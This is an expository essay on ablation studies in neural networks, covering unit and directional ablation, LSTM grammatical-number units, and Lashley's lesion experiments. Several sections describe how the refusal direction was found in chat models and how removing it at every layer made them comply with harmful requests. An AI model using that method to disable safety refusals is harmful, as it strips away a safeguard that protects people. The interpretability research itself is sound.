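# Why removing one unit or one direction can sharply change what a trained neural network does

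## Units, directions and what an ablation removes

In an ablation, a researcher disables one part of a system and records what the system can no longer do. Physiologists worked this way in the nineteenth century. The method is far easier to use on artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, because every internal quantity is a number in a computer's memory. A researcher can overwrite one number, rerun the program, compare the output and put the number back.

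Most single ablations do almost nothing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, disabled parts of image classifiers one at a time and found many that hardly mattered, including parts that responded strongly to one class of image and weakly to the rest. Occasionally, though, a very small removal eliminates one behavior and leaves the others nearly intact. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing one direction from their activations. Removing several units together can also do far more damage than their individual effects would suggest. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a set of four neurons in a language model. Disabling any one, two or three of them did mild damage, but disabling all four raised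 the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by five to six orders of magnitude.

The word "part" adds to the puzzle because it can mean a single number inside the network or a pattern across thousands of them.

### What a network is made of

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the resulting list. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, depend on the input.

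A layer's activations form a list of numbers called its activation vector, and a unit is one place in that list. If the layer has four units, the vector is a point in a four-dimensional space. In most layers, a unit is a single artificial neuron. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, slide small filters over the whole picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Morcos and colleagues count each feature map as one unit.

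Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each, called the residual stream. Each block of the model computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). This matters for ablations because, as Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the output of any part can influence any later part, however many layers lie between them.

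A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. Its entries are the weights in a weighted sum of units, and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can use a combination of a thousand units as easily as one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore distinguishes components, the places where computation happens, from features, the variables that the activations represent. A feature sometimes lies close to a single neuron or direction, but often it spreads over many coordinates.

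Researchers often find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long dictionary. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) used dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for GPT-2, an early language model whose smallest version has a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each direction in the dictionary has its own weight, and on any given token nearly all the weights are zero. A direction together with its weight is called an SAE feature.

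### Removing a unit

Ablating a unit means fixing its activation so that it no longer depends on the input. Methods differ in the value they use. If a unit's activation averages 2 over many inputs and is 3 on the current one, zero ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 2. Swap ablation, which the literature usually calls resample ablation, sets it to its value on some other input, perhaps 5. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list these along with counterfactual ablation, a more careful kind of swap in which the other input differs from the current one only in the aspect being studied. For a sentence about Mary and John going to the store, the other input would be the same sentence with different names.

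Zero is an arbitrary choice of "off" value, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, and it can push the network into states that never occurred in training. If the unit in the example never falls below 1, setting it to 0 gives later layers a value outside its normal range. Mean and swap ablation keep the network closer to its normal states, but they remove only what varies across the chosen set of inputs. If every input is an English sentence, whatever the unit contributes to English in general remains. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, mean ablation inserts one average value, which perhaps no real input produces, while swap ablation inserts real values and averages their effects.

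Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information that later layers would have used, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing makes later layers compute as if the input were different, or puts them in a state that no input would cause. Only deletion is relevant to the part's function, but a raw drop in performance includes both kinds of harm. There is also no simple rule for choosing the replacement value that does the least damage. In convolutional networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero throughout.

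### Removing a direction

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation vector its component along one direction and leaves everything at right angles to that direction alone. For an activation vector x and a direction r of length one, the new vector is

x′ = x − (r·x)r

where r·x, the dot product, is what one gets by multiplying the two vectors place by place and adding up. It measures how much of r the vector contains.

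In a layer of four units, the direction r = (½, ½, ½, ½) has length one because the squares of its entries sum to one. If the activation vector is x = (3, 1, 2, 2), its component along r is 1½ + ½ + 1 + 1 = 4. Ablating r subtracts 4r = (2, 2, 2, 2) from x and leaves (1, −1, 0, 0), whose component along r is zero.

Now suppose a researcher who knows nothing of r tries the units one by one. Zeroing the first unit gives (0, 1, 2, 2), and the component along r falls only from 4 to 2.5. Zeroing any other unit removes even less. It also does collateral damage, which shows up along a second direction at right angles to r, say s = (½, −½, ½, −½):

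| | Activation vector | Component along r | Component along s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (3, 1, 2, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| First unit set to zero | (0, 1, 2, 2) | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Directional ablation along r | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

If later layers use direction r for one behavior and direction s for another, zeroing the unit weakens the first behavior and corrupts the second, while removing direction r abolishes the first and leaves the second unchanged. A function can therefore be confined to one direction yet spread evenly over every unit in the layer, and a researcher who only removes units would call it distributed. This partly explains a complaint in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the obvious structural parts of networks, such as neurons, often don't match functional roles.

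Removing r leaves the value along s unchanged because the two directions are at right angles. A third direction, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the first unit by itself, overlaps with r, so removing r lowers its value from 3 to 1. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives a corrected formula for such cases, which sets one concept's score to zero and leaves the others unchanged. When all the concept directions are at right angles, the formula reduces to the plain subtraction above. A network with more features than dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so ablating any direction will probably affect other features too. Ablation can also remove several dimensions at once. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) looks for a subspace that holds the information about a concept and projects the activations onto the rest of the space.

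Ablating an SAE feature differs slightly from directional ablation. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* subtracts only the feature's contribution, which is its activation times its direction. If an SAE gave the direction r an activation of 3 in the example, this would remove 3 of the 4 and leave a component of 1. The remainder comes from other features that overlap with r, or from whatever the SAE failed to capture. Ablating an SAE feature and ablating the same direction entirely can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same behavior.

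### Selectivity, and what counts as a sharp deficit

A unit's responses suggest what it might be for before anyone ablates it. Morcos and colleagues measure these responses with a class selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience. The index is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, minus its mean activation on all the other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. A unit that averages 0.9 on photographs of dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0, which means no preference, to 1, which means the unit is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the index, which is that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. The index also describes only how a unit responds, so ablation is needed to test whether later layers depend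 on that response.

An ablation produces a sharp deficit when it greatly impairs one behavior, leaves other behaviors mostly intact, and does far more harm than control ablations of the same size. The controls matter because any removal reduces a network's capacity, so some decline proves little. Li and Subramani therefore compare ablating the suspected parts with ablating a random set that has the same number of parts of each type. They measure necessity as the accuracy after the random ablation minus the accuracy after the real one, divided by the intact accuracy. If a model scores 90 percent intact, 85 percent without the random set and 40 percent without the suspected set, the measure is 45/90, or one half.

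A random direction is a poor control for ablating a chosen direction. In a 768-dimensional space, it accounts on average for 1/768 of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes the vector very little and a harmless result is unsurprising. A better control is another direction that accounts for about as much of the activations' squared length as the chosen one.

The damage from an ablation may not be specific to one task, even when the controls come out well. Across six tasks and five language models, Li and Subramani identified the parts that mattered most for each task, then compared the damage from ablating a task's own set with the damage from ablating the other tasks' sets. For large parts (attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole blocks of neurons), one of their two selection methods gave a difference of only 0.7 percentage points, because these parts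 were important to all the tasks. For individual neurons, the same method gave a difference of 29.4 points. A researcher who had tested only the large parts, and only on the task of interest, would have found a striking deficit and wrongly concluded that those parts were specific to that task.

Among the large parts, the closest thing to a sharp deficit came from ablating those that were in the addition set but not in another task's set. This removed 95 percent of accuracy on addition, but also 25 percent on the other tasks, which is a substantial loss on tasks these parts were supposedly not for.

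### Necessary and sufficient

A part is necessary for a behavior if removing it abolishes the behavior, and sufficient if adding it produces the behavior. A part can have either property without the other. If two switches sit on parallel wires to a lamp, either one can light it, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If they sit one after the other on the same wire, both must be closed, which makes each necessary but not sufficient. Arditi and colleagues claim that their direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, since adding it also made the models refuse harmless requests.

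In this literature, "sufficient" can also describe parts that carry a behavior when the others are silenced. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested this kind of sufficiency on a small language model, counting single neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. Removing thirteen well-chosen components changed the model's next token, while removing thirteen random ones did not. Keeping only eight well-chosen components, with every other component at that position set to zero, was enough to produce the original token, while keeping eight random ones failed on all 115 predictions. Oskin also found that much of what the components add pushes against the winning token. Silencing the rest of the model removes that opposition too, which probably explains why fewer components are sufficient than are necessary. Sufficiency in isolation and sufficiency by addition are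 therefore different findings that need separate evidence.

### Three ways a system can be organized

A sharp deficit, even with good controls, shows that the behavior fails without the part, but not that the part performs the behavior. Biologists faced this problem long ago, and *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, is largely about how they dealt with it. The book uses an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory as a warning. Removing a certain resistor from a radio makes the radio hum, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress humming.

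Bechtel and Richardson describe several ways a system's behavior can depend on its parts. In simple localization, one part performs the whole function; their examples include the belief that the cell nucleus is responsible for genetic control. If a network works this way, one ablation should completely abolish the behavior and harm little else, while comparable ablations elsewhere should leave the behavior intact. Researchers often start by assuming simple localization, but it seldom turns out to be correct. Even when it is correct, it explains less than it seems to. Ylikoski points out in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that it identifies which part produces the effect but not how, so the same question has to be answered again about the part itself.

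In complex localization, distinct parts of a network carry out different steps of a function, so ablating each part should cause a different kind of harm. Imagine a network that adds two-digit numbers, with one part summing the digits and another handling the carry. Without the carrying part, it would still get 21 + 35 right but would answer 52 to 27 + 35. A researcher who scored only right and wrong would see a partial loss and might call the function distributed, but the pattern of errors would show that a distinct part handles the carry. Ylikoski adds that a step can serve more than one function. If subtraction used the same carrying part, ablating it would hurt both tasks, and this poor specificity would indicate shared machinery without counting against localization.

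In an integrated system, the parts depend on one another so much that none has a function of its own. Bechtel and Richardson's example is the chemistry of the cell, which biochemists of the early twentieth century treated as a linear sequence of reactions until the discovery of coenzymes showed that it was far from linear. The effect of an ablation in such a system should depend on the state of everything else, so the same ablation could be harmless in one setting and very damaging in another. The loss from removing several parts together should also bear no simple relation to the losses from removing each one alone. The four neurons of *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* fit that description, but they would also fit plain redundancy. Morcos and colleagues observe that copying the same information into several directions can protect a network, and if the four neurons carried copies of one signal,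 removing them would do no great harm until the last one was removed.

Bechtel and Richardson take from the economist Herbert Simon the idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which interactions within the parts matter more than interactions between them. Taking a system apart works to the extent that this condition holds. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that parts of neuroscience already rely on explanations for which it does not hold. Ylikoski recommends starting with the simple hypothesis anyway, because the way it fails is informative, whereas nobody knows how to study a system that resists all decomposition.

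A component can show the pattern that simple localization predicts, being both necessary and sufficient for a behavior, without doing the computation behind it. For example, removing a radio's power switch stops the sound, and joining the two loose wires restores it. The switch passes both tests, but it plays no part in turning a broadcast into sound.

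## The case that one unit or one direction carries the function

The strongest evidence for localization in language models comes from two experiments. A 2019 study traced a recurrent network's memory for grammatical number to two of its 1,300 units. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues eliminated most refusals in chat models by removing one direction. Later studies of newer models have largely confirmed the refusal result. They have also found that grammatical number is localized, but to a direction rather than two units.

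### Two units for grammatical number

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". A program that predicts text one word at a time can easily get the verb wrong when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", matching the verb to "car" instead of "boys" would give "greets". Linguists call an intervening noun like "car" an attractor.

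*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines how one network handles such sentences. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, a common design for language models before transformers. It reads one word at a time and carries an internal state from each word to the next. This one had two layers of 650 units and was trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The researchers gave it the beginning of a sentence and counted its answer as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the verb than to the wrong one.

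They then set the activation of each of the 1,300 units to zero, one unit at a time, and measured accuracy on every type of sentence. Only two of these ablations consistently reduced accuracy on the harder types to about 50 percent, the score for guessing.

| Subject and attractor | Example | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular | the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small loss |
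| Singular, plural | the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small loss | 54.2% |
| Plural, plural | the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | small loss |
| Singular, singular | the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | small loss | small loss |
| Plural, none | the boys greet | 100% | small loss | small loss |
| Singular, none | the boy greets | 100% | small loss | small loss |

"Small loss" here means less than 10 percent. Ablating unit 776 sharply lowers scores only when the subject is plural, and ablating unit 988 does so only when it is singular. If any damage to the network were enough to disrupt sentences with attractors, both ablations would have lowered the scores in both of the top rows. Noise is also an implausible explanation, because with 600 sentences per condition, random variation should move a score by only about two points.

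Neither ablation disrupted agreement over short distances, even with two adverbs between the subject and verb ("the boy most probably greets"). With a longer string of adverbs, as in "the boy openly and deliberately greets", ablation lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points even though the sentence contains no attractor, so distance seems to matter by itself. On sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent. Removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so the researchers would probably have missed it without the constructed sentences.

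The network still handles short-distance cases because its other units also represent number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the subject's number from the activity of all the units except these two. The classifier was correct for a few words after the subject, but it switched to the attractor's number when the attractor appeared. They identified ten units that behave this way. Removing all ten hurt agreement in the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

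The two units carry number only past an attractor or across a long gap, and a more distributed code handles the rest of agreement. Their function is narrower than anything a grammarian would have named in advance, and the experimenters could describe it only after the ablations showed which sentences the model got wrong.

### How the gates store, protect and release a number

Most ablation studies stop at the deficit. This one also explains how the two units work, which makes it much more convincing.

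Each LSTM unit has a memory value called its cell, C. At every word the network computes a candidate for the cell, C̃, which lies between −1 and 1, and three gates, which lie between 0 and 1. The cell and the unit's output h then follow from

C(new) = f × C(old) + i × C̃

h = o × tanh(C(new))

The forget gate f, despite its name, sets how much of the old value stays, and a value of 1 keeps all of it. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. The tanh function only squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

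Here is how a singular unit would ideally process "the boy near the cars", with invented round numbers:

| Word | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Candidate C̃ | Cell after the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

At "boy", the closed forget gate clears the cell's previous value, and the open input gate writes in −0.9, which in this unit stands for a singular subject. From "near" onwards, the forget gate is open and the input gate is closed. The cell therefore keeps its value, and the input gate multiplies every new candidate value by zero, including the one "cars" produces. After "cars" the network has to predict the verb, so the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−0.9), or about −0.72. The unit's weights to singular verb forms are negative, so this negative output raises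 the probability of those forms.

When Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates and cells of units 776 and 988, they found this scheme in both, with the roles of singular and plural swapped, except that the input gate stayed partly open for one word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun sets the number, as in "the car keys". The two units also inhibit each other, which helps ensure that the output layer receives only one grammatical number.

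To find what sets the gates at the right moments, the researchers fitted a regression that used the activity of all the units to predict how many phrases were still open at each word of a sentence. A few units had unusually large weights. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, followed a very regular pattern, rising from the subject to its verb and dropping abruptly afterwards, even when a clause in between contained its own verb.

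Unit 1150 also has extreme connections to the two number units. Its weights to their forget gates lie 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates lie 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which is the protected state in the last three rows of the table. After the verb, its activity turns negative, so the same weights push the gates the other way and the cells can take in a new subject. The regression that led to unit 1150 used no information about number, yet this unit has the strongest connections to these gates.

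Yet unit 1150 was among the 1,300, and zeroing it alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance. Removing the whole group of syntax units did more harm than removing random groups of the same size, clearly in four of five tests and marginally in the fifth. The timing signal probably has some backup that the stored grammatical number lacks. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, this is complex localization. One part controls the timing, two others store the number, and the output weights turn it into a choice of verb. The two storage units do not determine which noun is the subject.

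### The number units in later networks

The 2019 study reports that its key findings held for other random starting weights and settings. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested on a larger scale whether such units are an accident of training. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, they examined 20 LSTMs for Italian that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each network's units by individual effect, then removed the top one, the top two and so on up to ten. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, every network's accuracy fell to chance before they had removed four units. Removing more pushed accuracy below chance because the networks then chose the singular in most cases, apparently as a default.

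In 19 of the 20 networks, the gates behaved as they had in the English network. Seven of these used a single unit for both numbers, with negative values for singular and positive for plural. Grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives share with their nouns, was just as concentrated, and accuracy on it was close to chance after three ablations.

The Italian study also used the mechanism to predict a failure in intact networks. If one or two units hold the number of a distant subject, the network can hold only one such number at a time. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", it has to hold the number of "farmer" until "watches" while still holding the number of "boy" for "knows". Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the networks would get the outer verb ("knows") right and the inner verb ("watches") wrong. The results matched the prediction, with accuracy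 on the inner verb in such sentences falling below chance. Human readers also had more trouble with the inner verb, but they stayed above chance. The networks' failure may be the best single piece of evidence for localization in the LSTM, because it occurred without any ablation and so can't be a side effect of one.

The two-unit result has not reappeared in transformers, which have no cell that must hold grammatical number from word to word, since attention lets them fetch information directly from earlier tokens. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven transformer models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1 percent of residual-stream units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on new sentences.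 Accuracy fell by 7.6 percent on average, against 1.7 percent when they zeroed random units. The average drop ranged from under 1 percent in DeepSeek's model to about 21 percent in Google's Gemma, where the zeroed units numbered about 870.

This was not an exact repeat. The researchers chose units by their responses and did not ablate every unit separately, so they could have missed a rare unit that mattered greatly on its own. Still, removing hundreds of units usually did less damage than removing a single unit had done in the LSTM.

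Grammatical number looks much more localized in transformers when researchers search for directions. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, looking for directions along which a layer's activations vary a lot and to which the choice of verb is sensitive. In the late layers of every model, one direction met both criteria far more strongly than any other. Schiffman scored agreement by how often a prompt with a plural subject favors plural verbs more than a prompt with a singular subject does, so 0.5 is chance. Keeping only this direction gave scores of at least 0.91, removing it gave 0.25 or less, and reversing its sign gave 0.10 or less. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the sign lowered one model's probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that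 of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

A model with no information about number should score 0.5, which is chance, so if the score falls well below that after removal, the remaining activations must still carry some information that favors the wrong verb. One possible source is the attractor's number. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found another in Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter transformer, where some neurons near the output make the model less likely to choose the verb that agrees.

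Yao and colleagues also traced how grammatical number passes through this model. Ten neurons respond to the subject, an attention head carries the signal to the place where the model predicts the verb, and eight more neurons there affect the choice. Together these parts contain about one six-thousandth of the neurons in their layers. Setting them to their average values removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the right verb. Giving them the values from a sentence with the opposite number moved the preference 83 percent of the way to the other verb.

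The attention head's output has 256 dimensions, and one direction accounts for nearly all of its effect on agreement. Averaging that direction away removed 71 percent of the preference, while averaging away the other 255 dimensions did not reduce it. Yao and colleagues pruned the circuit partly by hand and do not regard it as complete. They also found that after 2 percent of its training, the model already handled agreement well with much more diffuse neurons, so good performance evidently does not require such a sparse circuit.

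The LSTM result therefore holds in part for newer models. They also concentrate information about grammatical number, but along a direction that many units share, so ablating one unit at a time can easily fail to reveal it.

### One direction for refusal

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests late in training, after they have learned to predict text. Arditi and colleagues looked for the internal basis of this behavior in 13 openly available models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

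They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. For each of these tokens, at each layer, they subtracted the average activation over the harmless instructions from the average over the harmful ones. Averaging tends to cancel whatever varies from one request to the next, such as the topic, and the subtraction removes what the two sets have in common. The resulting vector points from the typical harmless state to the typical harmful one.

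This gives many candidates, 160 for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on a second, smaller set of instructions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most among those that met some further conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's responses to harmless requests almost unchanged.

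They also excluded candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output may only represent the word "I", which begins many refusals, so removing it would suppress that word rather than the decision to refuse. In a later check, a model without the chosen direction could still write a stock refusal sentence when a user asked for one, which suggests that they avoided this problem.

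The researchers then removed the chosen direction at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 new harmful instructions. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, the share of replies containing a typical refusal phrase fell from 95 percent to 1 percent. Phrases are a crude measure, because a model can apologize and then comply, or skip the apology and say nothing harmful. A separate model therefore judged the content of the replies, and its judgments shifted the same way. When the researchers instead added the direction at a single layer, the models began to refuse harmless requests. One model, asked about the physical benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous.

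The models kept most of their other abilities after the direction was removed. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, the average loss was under 1 percent, although one 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 percent on school mathematics problems. The clear exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, so refusal and accuracy may overlap. If so, the losses suggest that the direction affects something a little broader than refusal, rather than that removing it damages unrelated abilities.

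Two studies support the basic result. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that removing a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B lowered refusal and adding it raised refusal. Removing it left the model's answers to multiple-choice questions essentially unchanged. Their evidence from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, was much weaker, and they treat it as only suggestive. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal in three models. It suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of other kinds of request, such as questions with missing information, which suggests that there are several refusal directions.

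### From three findings to a location

The localizing view concludes that a part of the network carries a particular behavior when the part is necessary, sufficient and specific to it. If removing the part abolishes the behavior, nothing else in the network can take over from it. If adding the part's signal produces the behavior, the part is more than a background condition that the behavior needs, such as a power supply. If other abilities survive the removal, the part was not doing some general job that everything depends on.

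The inference is stronger because the three properties don't always occur together. Schiffman also tested a task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last token, a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions was enough to preserve the right answer, and reversing the activations within it made the models choose the other name, but removing it left the behavior largely intact. Performance fell most of the way to chance only when Schiffman also removed a second subspace, at the token where the name repeats. A researcher who had only steered the model would have wrongly located the function at the last token.

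The case for all three properties (necessity, specificity and sufficiency) is stronger for the refusal direction than for the LSTM's number units. The evidence that units 776 and 988 are necessary is excellent, as is the evidence that they are specific, at least within agreement. Their sufficiency is more doubtful. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two units nearly always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb, perhaps because the short-range units interfered, so holding the number is evidently not enough to determine the output. The LSTM study does explain much more of the mechanism than the refusal experiment, showing how the units get their values, keep them and pass them on. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found attention heads that attend to the request and write to the refusal direction, but how later layers turn that signal into a polite refusal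 is still unexplained.

### How local the intervention was

The word "single" in the refusal result refers to one direction in activation space, not one place in the network. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the direction at every token, twice in each layer, once before the attention step and once after it. For a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 50 tokens, that makes 3,200 subtractions before the reply begins. Dozens of attention heads and neuron layers could each contribute to refusal, and the experiment would give the same result as long as they all wrote along that direction.

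Researchers remove the direction at every layer because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. This tests whether the model can refuse without using the direction at all, and it mostly can't. The result shows something important about how the model represents information relevant to refusal, but little about where it detects that a request is harmful or where it composes the reply.

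Adding the vector is a more local test, because Arditi and colleagues added it at only one layer, though at every token. Its success shows that the later layers can produce a refusal once the signal is present, using mechanisms that the vector did not supply.

The agreement experiments are stronger evidence that one unit or one direction carries the function. Zeroing unit 776 also affects every word of the sentence, but it is the same unit each time, with the same gates and weights. Yao and colleagues intervened on one attention head at the token where the model predicts the verb, and averaging away one direction in its output removed most of the preference for the correct verb form.

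### A vector chosen for its effect

Arditi and colleagues selected their vector by testing its effects. Removing it had to reduce refusal, adding it had to cause refusal, and removing it had to leave responses to harmless requests unchanged. These criteria closely match the three properties the view argues from, so it is unsurprising that the selected vector appeared necessary, sufficient and specific.

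This doesn't make the result circular, because the researchers reported the effects on instructions that weren't used to select the vector. The vector therefore hadn't merely fitted the quirks of a few prompts. The selection could also have failed, since no candidate would have met the conditions if refusal depended on hundreds of unrelated directions. All 13 models had a candidate that met them.

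Because the direction was selected from a set of candidates, the result shows that a direction with these effects exists. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find such a direction. The result does not show that the typical difference between harmful and harmless activations has these effects, because the rejected candidates were also differences between harmful and harmless activations.

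The selection scores also varied between models. Arditi and colleagues measured sufficiency by the log-odds that a model would begin its reply to a harmless request with a refusal, where zero means an even chance. Adding the vector gave an average of 7.7 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, which is near certainty, but only 0.13 in the 70-billion-parameter version, which barely passed. The vector counted as sufficient in both models, but it produced refusal reliably on this test only in the smaller one.

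The two LSTM units were also found by searching for large effects, and the largest of 1,300 effects will always look impressive. But the researchers then examined the gates, the output weights and the connections from unit 1150, none of which had been used to pick the two units. All of this evidence indicated that the two units store grammatical number.

For refusal, independent evidence complicates the view that one direction carries the function. Arditi and colleagues looked for the same refusal direction in four base models, which have not had chat training and do not refuse harmful requests. Harmful instructions already produced activations that pointed strongly along it, and harmless ones did not. Chat training apparently connected refusal to a distinction the model could already draw. Arditi and colleagues concede that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger". Because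 a base model can have that direction fully active and still not refuse, at least part of what makes a chat model refuse must lie elsewhere.

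## The case that functions are stored across the whole network

If part of what makes a chat model refuse lies outside the refusal direction, perhaps most of a network's functions are also spread across many parts. Supporters of this view, known as distributed storage, hold that many parts of a network jointly store each function and that each part serves many functions. They consider findings like the refusal direction real but unusual. The idea is older than artificial neural networks, and its best-known early evidence came from experiments on rats.

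### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, cut out pieces of their cerebral cortex and counted their errors. If the memory of a maze were stored in one place, only damage to that place should have erased it. The number of errors depended greatly on how much cortex he removed and hardly at all on where he removed it. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes the two principles he drew from this in 1929. Equipotentiality is the capacity of any intact part to carry out functions lost when other parts are destroyed. Mass action is the loss of efficiency in proportion to the extent of the injury.

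The effect of a lesion also depended on the task. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reports that a lesion covering more than 15 percent of the cortex seriously disturbed rats' memory of a complex maze, wherever the lesion was, while rats could lose up to half the cortex and still run a simpler maze.

Lashley thought this was true of only some functions. Rats that had learned to choose between a brighter and a darker option lost the habit only after damage to the striate area, the part of the cortex that receives signals from the eyes. Destroying that area also ruined the maze habit, even in rats that had been blind throughout their training, so it must have contributed something other than vision. The area was apparently interchangeable with the rest of the cortex in the maze task, even though it was specialized for the brightness task.

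W. W. Norton also describes a more local explanation for the maze results. A rat learns a maze by touch, smell and hearing as well as sight, so the "maze habit" may be dozens of separate associations, each stored in its own place. A larger lesion would then do more harm because it removes more of these associations, even if none of them is spread across the cortex.

Lashley's own data also fit his principles less well than he thought. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed the published error scores and lesion diagrams for rats with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9 percent. The five rats whose lesions reached the parietal and occipital cortex, towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after surgery, while the four with little or no damage there did not. But rats with lesions of under 5 percent in the same region showed no deficit, so Thomas accepted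 that size mattered too. Groups this small can't establish much, least of all that a lesion has no effect, but the results make it doubtful that location was irrelevant.

### Many small contributions

In the 1980s, researchers called connectionists began to model the mind with networks of simple units. These networks offered a possible mechanism for Lashley's pattern. Plunkett (1988), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, distinguishes localist models, in which one unit stands for a whole concept, from distributed models, in which knowledge is spread diffusely over the system. Bechtel (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, lists graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines gradually as damage increases, as an attraction of connectionism.

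The arithmetic behind graceful degradation is simple. An output unit adds up the contributions of the N units that feed into it. If the total is S and every contribution is the same size, each one is S/N. Removing k of them leaves

S − k × (S/N) = S × (1 − k/N)

so the total shrinks by the fraction k/N. With 100 units, removing one costs 1 percent and removing five costs 5 percent, whichever five they are.

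The output is affected even less, because it usually only has to stay on the right side of a threshold. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, counts an output that should be 1 as correct if it exceeds 0.9, which requires a total of about 2.2. Suppose the intact total is 10, with 100 units contributing 0.1 each. The output then stays correct until about 78 units are gone. If the intact total is only 3, again split equally among 100 units, the output fails once 27 are gone. Similarly, Lashley's rats could sustain much larger lesions in one maze than in the other before they began to make errors.

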